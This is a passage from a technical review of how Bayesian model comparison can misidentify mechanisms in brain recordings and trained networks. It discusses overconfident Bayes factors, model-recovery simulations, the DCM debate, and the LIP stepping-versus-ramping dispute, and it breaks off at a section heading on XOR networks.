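One of the three causes of overconfidence in the formula is the squared distance between the candidates' best predictions, $\|\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\|^2$, which typically grows with the number of observations. The coin example shows the same effect outside regression. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.42 has an average log-likelihood lead of 7.4 nats over both a 0.4 model and a 0.6 model. The standard deviation of the lead is 1.3 nats against the 0.4 model and 11.5 nats against the 0.6 model. The better candidate therefore almost always beats a rival that errs in the same direction, but often loses to one that errs in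 the opposite direction.

Another cause is flexibility that the candidates don't share. Oelrich and colleagues show that $\|H_1-H_2\|_F^2$ counts the degrees of freedom that belong to only one candidate. With a weak prior, if two candidates have ten predictors each and all are unrelated, the count is 20, which adds 10 to the variance. If the candidates share nine of the ten predictors, the count is 2, which adds 1.

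The remaining cause is assuming too little noise. If the true variance is four times the assumed variance, the distance term is four times as large as it would be if the true variance matched the assumed one, and the flexibility term is sixteen times as large. With a deterministic network, the analyst has to invent the noise variance, and nothing in the system prevents this mistake.

The formula also applies to the tanh example, because both candidates there are linear regressions. The squared distance between their best predictions is 1.04, which gives a variance of about 104, and the one unshared parameter adds 0.5. The standard deviation is therefore about 10 nats, one fifth of the false gating candidate's 50-nat lead. Repeating the experiment would give the same wrong answer nearly every time. A stable Bayes factor rules out the kind of overconfidence that Oelrich and colleagues analyse,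 but the selected mechanism can still be wrong.

### Why a few very different candidates are risky

Analysts are often advised to compare candidate models that differ widely, so that the set covers the extremes of the space of possible models. Oelrich and colleagues consider this a good strategy if the analyst can also include models between those extremes. They warn that with only a few candidates, the posterior probabilities are very likely to be overconfident.

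The variance formula depends on the distance between the candidates, and the degree of misspecification affects the variance only by limiting that distance. If both candidates are equally far from the truth, the squared distance between them is at most four times the squared distance from either one to the truth, and it reaches that limit when their errors are exactly opposite. Such candidates can therefore make very different predictions only if they are both badly wrong, and in that case small accidents in the data can produce a large Bayes factor.

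Adding candidates throughout the space helps because one of them is then likely to be near the truth. If the analyst in the fair-coin example allows every probability of heads from 0 to 1, 10,000 tosses concentrate the posterior around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. Both 0.4 and 0.6 become extremely improbable.

It is harder to construct intermediate models between candidate mechanisms. DCM comes closest, since an analyst can vary which connections exist and let their strengths vary continuously. But this covers only the kinds of variation the analyst thought of. In the tanh example, the gating candidate already includes every intermediate strength of gating, including none, and the true function is still outside the set. For trained networks, analysts often have two or three algorithms worked out by hand, such as Clock and Pizza, with no obvious series of algorithms between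 them.

The wiring diagrams of two candidates are also a poor guide to how volatile the Bayes factor between them will be. The versions of the economic model differed from the base model only in having a parameter fixed. Oelrich and colleagues extend their theorem to several outputs and find that disagreements between candidates matter most for combinations of outputs in which the candidates assume too little noise. Two circuits that differ by one connection could therefore have a more volatile Bayes factor than two that look unrelated.

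The theorem assumes random noise, which a deterministic network doesn't have, but the choice of prompts can supply the randomness instead. The two circuit hypotheses have mean squared errors of 0.49 and 0.50. If we assume a noise variance of 0.5, close to the size of the actual errors, the better hypothesis gains an average of 0.01 nats per prompt over the other. If that gain has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across prompts, then with 1,000 independently chosen prompts the lead averages 10 nats with a standard deviation of 16, and the worse hypothesis would come out ahead in about a quarter of such samples. With 10,000 prompts, the lead averages 100 nats with a standard deviation of 50, and the worse hypothesis would still come out ahead in about one sample in fifty.

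## Simulations in which the generating mechanism is known

An analyst can find out how often selection goes wrong for a particular candidate set by simulating data from a known model. In the simplest version, called model recovery, the analyst simulates data from each candidate in turn and checks whether the procedure selects the model that generated the data. If the procedure fails this test, the analyst has little reason to trust it on a brain or a trained network.

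### Free energy, AIC and BIC on simulated data

Penny ran this test on pairs of models in which one was a special case of the other. One pair were linear regressions for an fMRI signal with 351 time points. The full model had twelve predictors, and the nested model left out three of them. Penny drew the regression weights from the same prior that the fitted models used, varied the signal-to-noise ratio, and averaged the log Bayes factor over 1,000 simulated data sets at each ratio. These averages show which model each criterion favored on average, but not how often it recovered the true one.

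When noise was high enough to hide the signal, the data couldn't favour either model, and the difference in free energy correctly fell to zero. AIC and BIC favoured the nested model even when the full model had generated the data, because they still penalised the full model's three extra parameters, by 3 nats for AIC and 8.8 nats for BIC. This bias disappeared when the signal was stronger. When the nested model was true, more data strengthened the evidence for it under free energy and BIC, but not under AIC, whose penalty doesn't grow with the sample size.

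The other pair were DCMs of the three regions in the speech study. In the nested model, intelligible speech strengthened the connection from the back temporal region to the frontal region. In the full model, it also strengthened the connection from the back temporal region to the front temporal region. When the full model had generated the data, free energy identified it, but AIC and BIC did not, even with a strong signal.

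Penny traced the failure to an indirect route in the nested model. Speech cannot affect the front temporal region directly in that model, but it can do so through the frontal region if the connection between the two regions is very strong. The estimated strength of that connection was typically 1.5, compared with 0.3 in the full model. The full model therefore fitted only slightly better, and most of the difference in free energy came from complexity. The prior for the connection had a standard deviation of 0.5, so the complexity penalty is about 4 nats larger for an estimate of 1.5 than for one of 0.3.

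Free energy thus selected the right wiring largely because the prior favored weak connections and the simulated connection was weak. If the prior's standard deviation had been 2, its penalties on the same two estimates would have differed by only about 0.3 nats. In a brain where that connection was strong, the prior would have counted against the true model.

When the nested model was true, free energy favoured it by 3 nats only once the signal was ten times as large as the noise. In the recording on which Penny based the simulation, the signal was a fifth as large as the noise, and the two models' free energies differed by 0.11 nats. Penny suggests comparing families of models across a group of subjects in such cases.

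### Seven wiring rules for one cortical circuit

Klinger, Motta and colleagues (2021), in *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, asked whether a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, is enough on its own to identify a circuit. They studied a barrel, a cluster of about 2,000 neurons in the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch. They had no complete connectome of a barrel, so they simulated connectomes from seven candidate circuits.

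| Candidate | Wiring rule |
|---|---|
| Random | Every neuron of a given type has the same chance of connecting to any other neuron |
| Distance-dependent | The chance of a connection falls with the distance between neurons |
| Layered | Neurons connect within a layer and forward to the next, with two to four layers |
| Synfire chain | Each pool of neurons connects to every neuron in the next pool, and pools can share members |
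| FEVER | Random wiring, adjusted so that the network can hold a representation of a stimulus steady |
| Antiphase inhibition | Excitatory neurons favour partners with similar preferences, inhibitory neurons favour partners with opposite ones |
| Self-organizing | Connections form and disappear according to the timing of the neurons' activity |

They had to modify several of these candidates to match what was already known about barrels. For example, a strictly layered network has no two-way connections between neurons, but such connections are common in a barrel, so they added random connections within each layer. All seven candidates also had to match the same overall connection rates, so that density could not be used to tell them apart.

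These circuits are easier to simulate than to describe with a likelihood, so Klinger and colleagues used approximate Bayesian computation, which replaces the likelihood with a comparison between simulated and observed data. The algorithm draws a candidate and its parameters from the prior, simulates a connectome and reduces it to six statistics. Four measure how often connections run both ways within and between the excitatory and inhibitory populations. The fifth counts loops of five connections, and the sixth measures whether excitatory neurons with many incoming connections also have many outgoing ones.

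If the six numbers are close enough to those of the observed connectome, the algorithm keeps the simulation. It then varies the parameters of the simulations it kept and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. A candidate's posterior probability is, in effect, its share of the simulations that remain.

No single statistic could separate all seven candidates. In three repetitions with all six statistics and an error-free connectome, the posterior concentrated on the correct candidate, whichever of the seven had generated the data.

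They then simulated measurement error by removing 15% of the connections and reinserting them at random. None of the candidates allowed for such errors, so all seven were misspecified. Average accuracy in the three repetitions was 83.0%, 99.8% and 100.0%, so the procedure usually still worked but was less stable. When they added an unknown error rate to every candidate, with a prior mean of about 17%, recovery was as good as it had been without errors. This fix required knowing what kind of error to add. Klinger and colleagues argue that this is realistic for connectomes, because researchers can measure the error rates of their reconstruction methods.

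Missing data did little harm if the gaps were spread out. Reconstructing about 10% of the neurons across the whole barrel was enough to identify the right candidate, even with 25% of the connections wrong. But reconstructing everything inside a cube with one eighth of the barrel's volume gave an average accuracy of only 67%, and a smaller cube gave 17%, close to the 14% expected from guessing.

### Removing the true circuit

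Klinger and colleagues also removed the true model from the candidate set and ran the comparison on the remaining six. The posterior concentrated on one or two candidates, as the theory for M-open settings predicts. It did not spread evenly, which would have warned the analyst that something was missing. When the true model was the random, distance-dependent or FEVER circuit, the posterior was especially likely to favor another of these three.

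They reply that the result is still useful. The candidates with zero posterior probability were almost always those furthest from the true circuit, so an analyst may be able to reject them safely even if the set does not include the true circuit.

This is reasonable as long as "furthest" refers to the six statistics. But circuits with similar statistics can work differently. A FEVER network can hold a representation steady because its connections fit together in a particular way, and a distance-dependent network with similar statistics need not have that property. Rejecting a candidate also does not refute every part of it. In the tanh example, the additive candidate had a posterior probability of practically zero, yet its assumption that B does not act on A's connection was correct. The evidence for the reply is also limited, because the comparison was run only once for each removed model.

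In a related test, they simulated connectomes from circuits intermediate between the random and distance-dependent candidates. The posterior shifted gradually from one to the other, as an analyst would want. In the middle of the range, however, some probability went to FEVER, which had not been used to generate the data.

### Recurrent networks trained on two tasks

Klinger and colleagues wrote a different wiring rule for each of the seven candidates. To see what happens without such rules, they trained eight recurrent artificial networks, whose units feed back into one another. Four learned to distinguish textures and four to memorize sequences. Each started with every possible connection. Whenever a network's performance levelled off, they removed the weakest 10% of its connections and resumed training.

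At 24% connectivity, which is realistic for a barrel, the networks still performed as well as ever, but the six statistics barely separated the two groups. The sensitivity index $d'$, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations, was only 0.495. Pruning the networks to well below 11% connectivity raised it to 1.45. Keeping them at 24% but ignoring the weaker half of the connections when calculating the statistics raised it to 1.61, which was enough to tell with 85% accuracy which task a network had learned.

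The original statistics record whether a connection exists but not how strong it is, and much of the difference between the two groups was in connection strength. Statistics that identify a designed wiring rule almost perfectly can therefore be nearly useless for determining what a trained network does. This part of the study involved no posterior probabilities, because training a new network for every simulated draw would have taken too long.

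### Neurons missing from the model

Recordings of brain activity usually cover only a few of the neurons involved. In *Fitting summary statistics of neural data with a differentiable spiking network simulator*, Bellec, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects the inferred connections. They built a target network of 500 simulated neurons, 69 of which they had fitted to recordings from a monkey's visual cortex. They then fitted new networks to the activity of those 69 neurons and compared the estimated connections among the 69 with the true ones.

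The study estimates connection strengths within one kind of model and does not select among candidates. It is still relevant to selection, because leaving out the other 431 neurons misspecifies the model in the same way as leaving a region out of a DCM. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and negative for a match worse than guessing the average.

| Fitted network | Correlations between neurons | Connections |
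|---|---|---|
| 69 neurons, maximum likelihood | negative | little relationship |
| 69 neurons, also fitted to activity statistics | 0.95 | little relationship |
| 500 neurons, 431 of them unrecorded, also fitted to activity statistics | 0.97 | 0.63 |

The last two networks reproduce the correlations about equally well, but only the larger one has connections that resemble the true ones. An analyst who judged the 69-neuron network by its simulated activity would have had no reason to doubt its connections. When the target itself had only 69 neurons, all of them recorded, maximum likelihood recovered the connections well, so the unrecorded neurons caused the errors in the 69-neuron network's connections.

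Adding only ten hidden neurons to the model reduced the problem, even though that was not the right number. A larger hidden population made the inferred connections more accurate. Including a rough approximation of the missing part of a system can therefore be much better than leaving it out.

### Testing each candidate on its own

Posterior probabilities only compare candidates with one another. *A Hypothesis-First Framework for Mechanistic Model Evaluation and Selection in Neuroimaging* (Boutet and Baillet, 2025) instead tests each candidate separately against the data, so all of them can fail.

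They simulated signals with the Wilson–Cowan equations, which describe how an excitatory and an inhibitory population of neurons affect each other. In the larger of two experiments, they connected four such regions and generated 20 samples that differed in the strength of the connections into region 1. Stronger input would normally increase that region's power between 8 and 15 Hz. They reversed this relationship by raising the region's activation threshold along with its input. They also changed the coupling from excitatory to inhibitory neurons in all four regions.

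For each candidate, the method simulates signals at many parameter settings and weights each setting by how well it reproduces the frequency spectra of all four regions. It then predicts the power in region 1 from the weighted average and regresses that power on connection strength. Five tests compare this regression's slope, intercept and errors with those in the data.

| What the candidate allows to vary | Tests passed |
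|---|---|
| Coupling, with one value for all regions | 0 of 5 |
| Threshold in region 1 | 0 of 5 |
| Threshold in region 1, and coupling with one value for all regions (true) | 5 of 5 |
| Threshold and coupling, separately in each region | 3 of 5 |
| All parameters, each with one value for all regions | 0 of 5 |
| Threshold and coupling, each with one value for all regions | 1 of 5 |

If the true candidate had been missing, each of the others would have failed at least two tests, so the analyst would have known something was wrong. The last candidate also shows why the method uses the full spectra. Boutet and Baillet expect that this candidate could reproduce the power in region 1 if fitted to that alone, but changing the threshold everywhere distorts the spectra of the other regions.

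However, a failed test does not mean that the mechanism is absent. The candidate with separate values in each region includes the true mechanism but failed two tests because of its extra flexibility. In the simpler experiment, a candidate with every parameter free also included the true mechanism but failed all five tests. Each experiment used a single set of 20 samples, so the results don't show how often the method is wrong.

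Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, measured error rates for a comparable check on epidemic models. They used a standard model, in which people become infected and then recover with immunity, to simulate 1,000 outbreaks in a population of 100, each followed for ten time steps. For each of five candidate models, they trained a neural network on 2,000 simulations to estimate the model evidence. They rejected a candidate if its evidence for an outbreak was unusually low compared with its evidence for data simulated from that candidate.

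At a 5% threshold, the checks rejected the true model in 3.6% of outbreaks. They rejected a model in which nobody recovers in 41.9%, and a model in which the risk of infection doesn't depend on how many people are infected in 42.0%, so both wrong models passed more than half the time. A model in which people can lose their immunity passed about as often as the true one. That is less of a failure, because the two models are practically the same if immunity fades slowly enough. Flexible models are generally harder to check this way. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) also found misspecification harder to detect when a model had many parameters to estimate.

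### Candidates that noise makes indistinguishable

Gloeckler, Manzano-Patrón and colleagues (2026) tested recovery in much larger candidate sets in *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control*. They trained a neural network on simulated data to return posterior probabilities for models assembled from a library of components. In one test, each model was a sum of simple functions plus noise, and the network had to identify which of 200 models had generated the data.

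With a library of 15 functions, the top-ranked model was the true one 80% of the time. With 100 functions, this fell to 50%, although the true model was still among the top five in 90% of cases. In one example, the true function contained a logarithm, but the data supported a square root about equally well, even with 1,000 observations. The two functions have similar shapes over the range tested, and the difference between them was obscured by noise.

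They also applied the method to diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water in the brain to infer the directions of nerve fibres. The candidate models allowed up to three fibre directions in each small volume of tissue. On simulated data, the method ranked the true model first only 35% of the time, but placed it in the top five 93% of the time.

Poor approximation of the evidence explains little of this. On real scans, the network's results agreed closely with separate estimates of the model evidence ($R^2 = 0.97$). The main cause is that models with two and three fibre directions predict almost the same signal unless the noise is very low, partly because the third direction usually contributes little under the prior. A correct posterior should then be spread across several candidates.

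The network's probabilities were well calibrated on simulated data, meaning that candidates given a probability of 70% were true about 70% of the time. Gloeckler and colleagues point out that this can be checked only when the true model is in the set of candidates. Real data may also look unlike anything in the network's training simulations. Chatha and colleagues note that a theorem guarantees that standard Bayesian inference settles on the closest parameter values when the model is wrong, but that no such theorem yet exists for neural methods of this kind.

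### When the simulated truth is too tidy

A procedure can pass a model-recovery test and still give the wrong answer on the real system. Suppose the analyst in the tanh example had first run such a test, simulating 40 recordings from each candidate at its best-fitting weights. The procedure would identify the correct candidate practically every time for data from the gating candidate, and about 95% of the time for data from the additive one. On the real unit, the same procedure would select gating with near certainty, although the unit does no gating.

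Klinger and colleagues made the test stricter by removing the true model from the set. But the removed model, like those that remained, had a simple wiring rule for each population of neurons. They suggest that this uniformity partly explains why their method tolerated so many errors and missing neurons. If each neuron in a real barrel had its own specific pattern of connections, we could infer much less about the other neurons from a small sample.

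Bellec and colleagues also built their target network from the same equations as the networks they fitted to it, and Boutet and Baillet used one simulator for both the data and the candidates. Of the known mechanisms, those of the trained recurrent networks are the least tidy, because training gave each network its own pattern of connections without a stated wiring rule. These were the networks that the six statistics could barely distinguish at realistic connectivity.

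## What brain recordings show

Nobody knows the true circuit behind a real brain recording, so an analyst can't mark the selected model right or wrong as in a simulation. They can still check whether the method selects the same model in a different sample of people. In a few cases, they can also compare the result with independent evidence from electrodes inside the brain.

### Where speech enters the network

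The speech recordings that Penny and colleagues analysed with 448 models come from *The Cortical Dynamics of Intelligible Speech* (Leff, Schofield and colleagues, 2008), which compared 216 DCMs of the same three regions. In its best model, sound entered the back temporal region, and intelligible speech strengthened that region's connection to the front temporal region by 76% and to the frontal region by 150%.

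Penny and colleagues reached the same conclusion with the larger set of models and a different approximation to the evidence. Their fixed-effects analysis gave the back temporal region a probability of 1.00. The log evidence for the front temporal region was 25 nats lower, which corresponds to odds of about 10¹¹ to 1 against it.

Oelrich and colleagues checked how much this result depends on which people were scanned. After removing one duplicate, they had data from 25 people. They resampled these people 10,000 times, so that some appeared more than once in a sample and others not at all, and repeated the comparison on each sample. A "non-negligible fraction" of the samples conclusively supported the front temporal region.

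Odds of 10¹¹ to 1 can be this fragile because the log odds are summed over people. A lead of 25 nats from 25 people averages about 1 nat each. If each person's log Bayes factor is an independent draw from a normal distribution centred on 1 nat, the total has a standard deviation five times the standard deviation between people. The table shows how often a new sample of 25 would then favour the other region by more than 3 nats. The spreads are illustrations, not estimates from the study.

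| Standard deviation between people (nats) | Samples that favour the other region by more than 3 nats |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 29% |

A few influential people could have the same effect. Any given person is missing from about 36% of resamples, so a lead that comes mostly from one or two people often disappears.

The back temporal region may still be the right answer. But if all the listeners shared one circuit and one of the models described it correctly, each listener's data would on average favour the true region, and reversals would become rare as people were added. Reversals in a noticeable share of samples suggest that the listeners differ, that the models' errors affect some listeners' results more than others', or that 25 people are too few. The random-effects analysis had already left room for doubt, with an exceedance probability of 0.78 for the back region.

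Leff and colleagues also called their best model a "forward" system, meaning that speech mainly strengthens connections leading up the language hierarchy. Penny and colleagues tested this separately. They took the 64 models in which sound enters the back temporal region and grouped them by whether speech alters more forward connections or more backward ones.

| Connections that speech alters | Posterior probability, fixed effects | Expected frequency, random effects | Exceedance probability |
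|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly forward | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Equally forward and backward | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Mostly backward | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The two group analyses roughly agree here, and neither identifies the direction with near certainty. The data strongly support the claim that speech alters some connection, since models without such a change score 38 nats lower, but only moderately support the "forward" label. Reporting only the best model would hide this difference.

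### The dispute over dynamic causal modelling

In *Response to commentaries on our paper*, Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues (2013) defended a much broader critique of DCM that they had published the year before. They had objected that the number of possible models explodes, doubted that the selection procedure was valid, and saw problems with how researchers validate the models.

The number of possible models grows very quickly with the number of regions. With three regions there are six directed connections, and each can be absent, present and constant, or present and altered by speech. Sound can enter any of seven combinations of regions. This gives $3^6\times7=5{,}103$ models. Penny and colleagues fitted the 448 of these (9%) in which all six connections exist. With five regions the total is about 10¹¹, and with eight it is about 10²⁹.

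Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan (2013) replied for the developers of DCM in *Model selection and gobbledygook*, and Breakspear commented separately. In their rejoinder, Lohmann and colleagues welcomed the debate about DCM's validity as "long overdue". Many of the same issues had come up two years earlier, when Friston's *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality* (2011) answered a review in which Roebroeck and colleagues had warned about small candidate sets, excess parameters and missing regions.

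Friston replied that researchers already compared hundreds of models, and that analysts need not restrict the set to simple ones because the model evidence automatically penalizes excess parameters. This is a good answer to the worry about overfitting, but it doesn't help with the thousands of models that nobody fitted, each of which implicitly has a prior probability of zero. Bayesian model reduction has since largely removed the computing problem, but only for pruned versions of one full model, so Lohmann and colleagues' objection still applies to all other models.

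Friston also called it a misconception that leaving out a key region gives misleading answers, because a connection in DCM can stand for a route through omitted regions. He added that estimates from part of a network are often consistent with those from the whole.

This defence works when the omitted region, say region 3, only relays signals from region 1 to region 2, because stimulating region 1 really would change region 2. It fails when region 3 drives both of the others and its signals reach region 1 first. Region 1's activity then predicts region 2's, and the model may include a connection from 1 to 2, but stimulating region 1 would not affect region 2. Friston noted that the experimental inputs can stand in for signals from missing regions, but this works only to the extent that region 3's activity follows those inputs.

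He similarly argued that any sufficiently flexible model of blood flow will do, because the choice hardly changes the estimated neural connections. Fales and colleagues later tested SPM on simulated data with a different blood response, and their results are less reassuring.

The doubts about the selection procedure are partly justified. Resampling the speech data shows that a fixed-effects probability of 1.00 can depend heavily on the sample. The random-effects method, which predates the critique, fixes much of that problem but doesn't correct errors that every candidate model shares.

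The objection about validation is the hardest to answer from within DCM. Even if all 448 models were poor, the best of them would still rank first, and Penny and colleagues don't claim that the winner is true. But researchers who report that speech enters the brain's language network at a particular place are making a claim about the brain, and that claim needs evidence from outside the model comparison.

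### Checking the answer with electrodes

David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, obtained such evidence from rats bred to have absence epilepsy. At rest, these rats have a seizure about once a minute, each lasting about 20 seconds. Earlier recordings had shown that the seizures start in the part of the touch cortex that serves the face and spread from there to other regions, so the researchers had a good idea of the right answer before they fitted any model.

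Researchers scanned six rats with a form of fMRI that measures blood volume, while recording EEG from the skull. They modelled three regions that the seizures affected strongly: the barrel cortex (part of the touch cortex), the thalamus and the striatum. Any of the three could be the driver, and each possible driver had five one-way wiring patterns, giving fifteen candidate dynamic causal models (DCMs). Each model used the seizure timing from the EEG as input to its supposed driver. The researchers then recorded 72 seizures with electrodes in the same three regions of five other rats.

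They also tried Granger causality, which infers that one region drives another if its past activity improves predictions of the other's present activity.

| Data and method | Region identified as the driver |
|---|---|
| fMRI, Granger causality on the recorded signals | Striatum |
| fMRI, Granger causality after removing the estimated effects of blood flow | Barrel cortex |
| fMRI, DCM | Barrel cortex |
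| Electrodes inside the brain | Barrel cortex |

Differences in blood response between regions explain the wrong answer in the first row. The seizures began in the barrel cortex, where the estimated blood response was 21 seconds wide at half its height, compared with 7 seconds in the thalamus and 8.5 in the striatum. Because the barrel cortex had the slowest signal, methods that rely on the earliest signal picked a different region. DCM estimated a separate blood response for each region, so it could correct for the delay.

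Sampling an accurate signal too slowly can also create false connections in this kind of analysis. Friston gives an example with three regions in which region 2 excites region 3, region 3 inhibits region 1, and region 2 has no direct connection to region 1. If we record activity only once per unit of time, region 2's influence can reach region 1 through region 3 between observations. When each observation is predicted from the last, the correct coefficient from region 2 to region 1 is therefore −0.044. Testing whether that coefficient is zero would lead us to infer a direct connection that doesn't exist.

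DCM's success was fairly consistent across animals. When David and colleagues averaged over the five wiring patterns for each driver, the barrel cortex came first in all six rats. Random guessing among three regions would produce this result about once in 729 attempts. The rankings of individual models were less stable. In two rats the best model had the striatum as the driver, although in one of them its lead was under 3 nats. The best model for the group won mainly because its evidence was very high in one rat.

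The electrode recordings support the barrel cortex as the driver, but they don't identify a particular wiring diagram. On average, the first spike peaked in the barrel cortex 5.5 milliseconds before the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before the striatum, though in one rat the thalamus came first. A separate measure of how one region's signal depends on another's also indicated that the barrel cortex drove both of the other regions. It showed no consistent direction between the thalamus and the striatum, so it doesn't show which of the five candidate patterns driven by the barrel cortex is correct. None of the candidates included two-way connections, although the cortex and thalamus are known to form a loop.

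DCM therefore found the right driver with models that were wrong in several other ways. David and colleagues call the models' neural activity a caricature, because the estimated responses last about 2 seconds and can't produce the seizures' oscillations of 7 to 9 cycles per second. The selection worked because the candidates differed in an effect large enough to detect despite these errors. In the winning model, activity in the barrel cortex led the other regions by about 1.5 seconds, close to the delay with which seizures had spread in earlier electrode recordings. In the tanh example, by contrast, the neglected curve had the same effect on the data as the connection under test.

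Friston (2009), in *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, wrote that the rat study had turned some of the conceptual arguments against Granger causality into "empirical facts". That is fair for the effect of uneven blood flow, but the study gives weaker support for the typical use of DCM, in which the signals are much smaller than a seizure's, the subject's EEG doesn't supply the timing of the input, and nobody knows whether the true driver is among the chosen regions.

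Researchers have fewer chances to make such checks in people. *Causality within the Epileptic Network* describes electrodes inside the skull as the gold standard for validating combined EEG and fMRI in patients with focal epilepsy. Daunizeau, Lemieux and colleagues (2013), in *An electrophysiological validation of stochastic DCM for fMRI*, instead used EEG recorded at the same time as fMRI to assess whether stochastic DCM, which includes random neural fluctuations, could explain changes in the EEG's frequencies. This tests the activity that DCM infers, but circuits with different connections can produce similar activity.

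### Steps or ramps in single neurons

Recording from single neurons avoids the problem of blood flow, but the choice of candidate models can still determine the result. The best-known case is the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the monkey's parietal cortex. In the usual experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, decides which way they are moving overall, and answers by moving its eyes. Averaged over many trials, the firing rates of many LIP neurons ramp up before one choice and down before the other.

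The standard explanation for the ramp is drift-diffusion, in which a decision forms as noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound. The ramp would then be the accumulating evidence. Huk and Meister (2012), in *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, cautioned that activity correlated with a decision doesn't establish which computation produces it.

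Averaging over trials can completely hide whether a neuron's firing rate jumps or climbs smoothly. Suppose the rate jumps from 20 to 60 spikes per second at a moment that is equally likely to fall anywhere within one second. The average over trials then rises in a straight line from 20 to 60, just as it would if the rate climbed steadily on every trial. But halfway through the second, a steadily climbing rate is 40 on every trial, while a jumping rate is 20 on half of the trials and 60 on the other half. An analyst can distinguish the two only by modelling the spikes on single trials.

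Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) compared a ramping model with a stepping model in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*. In the ramping model, a neuron's hidden firing rate drifted noisily towards a bound, while in the stepping model it jumped once, at a time that varied between trials. They scored the models with the deviance information criterion, a Bayesian measure that combines fit with a penalty for flexibility but isn't the model evidence. The stepping model better described roughly three quarters of the neurons whose firing differed between the choices.

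In a published comment, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) argued that the conclusion depended on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence, and that accumulation models explained the existing data better. Latimer and colleagues replied that they had claimed only a better statistical description of most of the neurons than the diffusion-to-bound model gave. Their comparison supports that narrower claim, but the word "reveal" in their title goes further, because it implies that the steps are part of the mechanism.

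Chandrasekaran, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues (2018) then asked how much the result depended on details unrelated to steps or ramps. In *Brittleness in model selection analysis of single neuron firing rates*, they simulated data from one theory with small departures from the fitted models, such as slightly different spiking statistics, a second signal mixed in with the decision, or parameters that drifted during the session. Each of these departures could make the selection favour the wrong theory. The team also found signs of such features in recordings from macaque cortex.

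A simplified version of the jumping and smooth neurons shows how spiking statistics can have this effect. The true neuron ramps smoothly, and its expected spike count in a 100-millisecond window halfway through each trial is always 4. The ramping candidate predicts Poisson counts with a mean of 4. The stepping candidate predicts Poisson counts with a mean of 2 or 6, each with probability one half. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so the ramping candidate predicts a variance of 4. The stepping candidate predicts a variance of 8 because its rate also varies between trials.

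If the neuron's spikes are Poisson, the true ramping candidate gains about 0.14 nats per trial. If the spikes are instead more irregular, with a variance of 8 (a negative binomial distribution), but the underlying rate is still the same on every trial, the stepping candidate gains about 0.13 nats per trial. After 200 trials it leads by about 26 nats on average, although the neuron never steps. The real comparison was more complicated because the ramping candidate allowed noisy ramps and both candidates had to explain the whole time course, but both assumed Poisson spiking.

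Members of the original team tested this possibility in *Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking responses of LIP neurons during decision-making* (Zoltowski, Latimer and colleagues, 2019) by giving both candidates more realistic spiking. Stepping was still the preferred model for more neurons than ramping was, so Poisson spiking alone did not explain the original result. They then made the ramping candidate more flexible by giving it a nonzero baseline and an output that levels off as the hidden variable rises.

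| Ramping candidate | Result against stepping |
|---|---|
| Linear ramp, Poisson spiking | Stepping better for roughly three quarters of neurons |
| Linear ramp, non-Poisson spiking in both candidates | Stepping better for more neurons than ramping |
| Ramp with a baseline and a compressed output, non-Poisson spiking in both candidates | Roughly equal numbers for each |

Part of the stepping model's advantage had therefore come from the particular form of the ramp it was compared with. The true rate may have levelled off at high values, as in the tanh example, and a stepping model can approximate that better than a straight ramp can. The improved ramping model still didn't settle the question in favour of accumulation, because for many neurons it fitted best with so much random variation in the hidden variable that its ramps could resemble jumps. Zoltowski and colleagues concluded that the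 two descriptions might be less distinct than they sound.

Recording more spikes from single neurons might not resolve this, because a neuron's spikes only sparsely sample its underlying rate on each trial. Averaging over similar neurons recorded simultaneously would help, but *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains why this was difficult in LIP. Neurons there that respond to the same part of the visual field are not grouped together, so older electrodes rarely recorded many of them at once.

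Newer probes record from hundreds of neurons at once. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, used them in LIP. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, judge that the results provide further evidence for drift-diffusion. The results favour gradual accumulation in the population as a whole, but they don't rule out steps in some of its neurons.

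*Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* reports another set of LIP recordings, covering 3,566 neurons in two monkeys. The monkey first moved its eyes to a neutral target to show that it had finished deciding, then reported the direction of the dots. In the usual task, a single eye movement signals both. A neuron's activity could be related to when the decision ends, to what the monkey decides, or to both, and neither the stepping nor the ramping candidate distinguishes these possibilities.

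*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* offers a candidate that combines gradual and abrupt change. A shared variable $z$ accumulates evidence from a series of clicks until it reaches a bound at $B$ or $-B$, when the animal commits to a choice. The firing rate of neuron $n$ is

$$\lambda^{(n)}(t)=h\big(w^{(n)}z(t)+b(t)\big),$$

where $h$ is a smooth function that keeps the rate positive and $b(t)$ is a baseline that can change over time. The weight $w^{(n)}$ has one value while evidence accumulates and another after commitment, and the switch happens in all the recorded neurons at once.

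With a steady baseline, if a neuron's weight is zero before commitment and large afterwards, its firing rate would stay constant and then jump. If the weight is nonzero and the same throughout, the rate would ramp and then level off. If only the original two models were compared, the first neuron would count as evidence for stepping and the second as evidence for ramping, although both follow the same accumulating variable.

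## Small networks in which every candidate can be checked

Nobody can list every mechanism that might drive a neuron in LIP, so the comparison may always omit a better model than stepping or ramping. In an artificial network with a handful of units, however, an analyst can test every circuit. If the search still doesn't identify a single mechanism, missing candidates and noisy recordings are not the cause.

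### An exhaustive search of an XOR network

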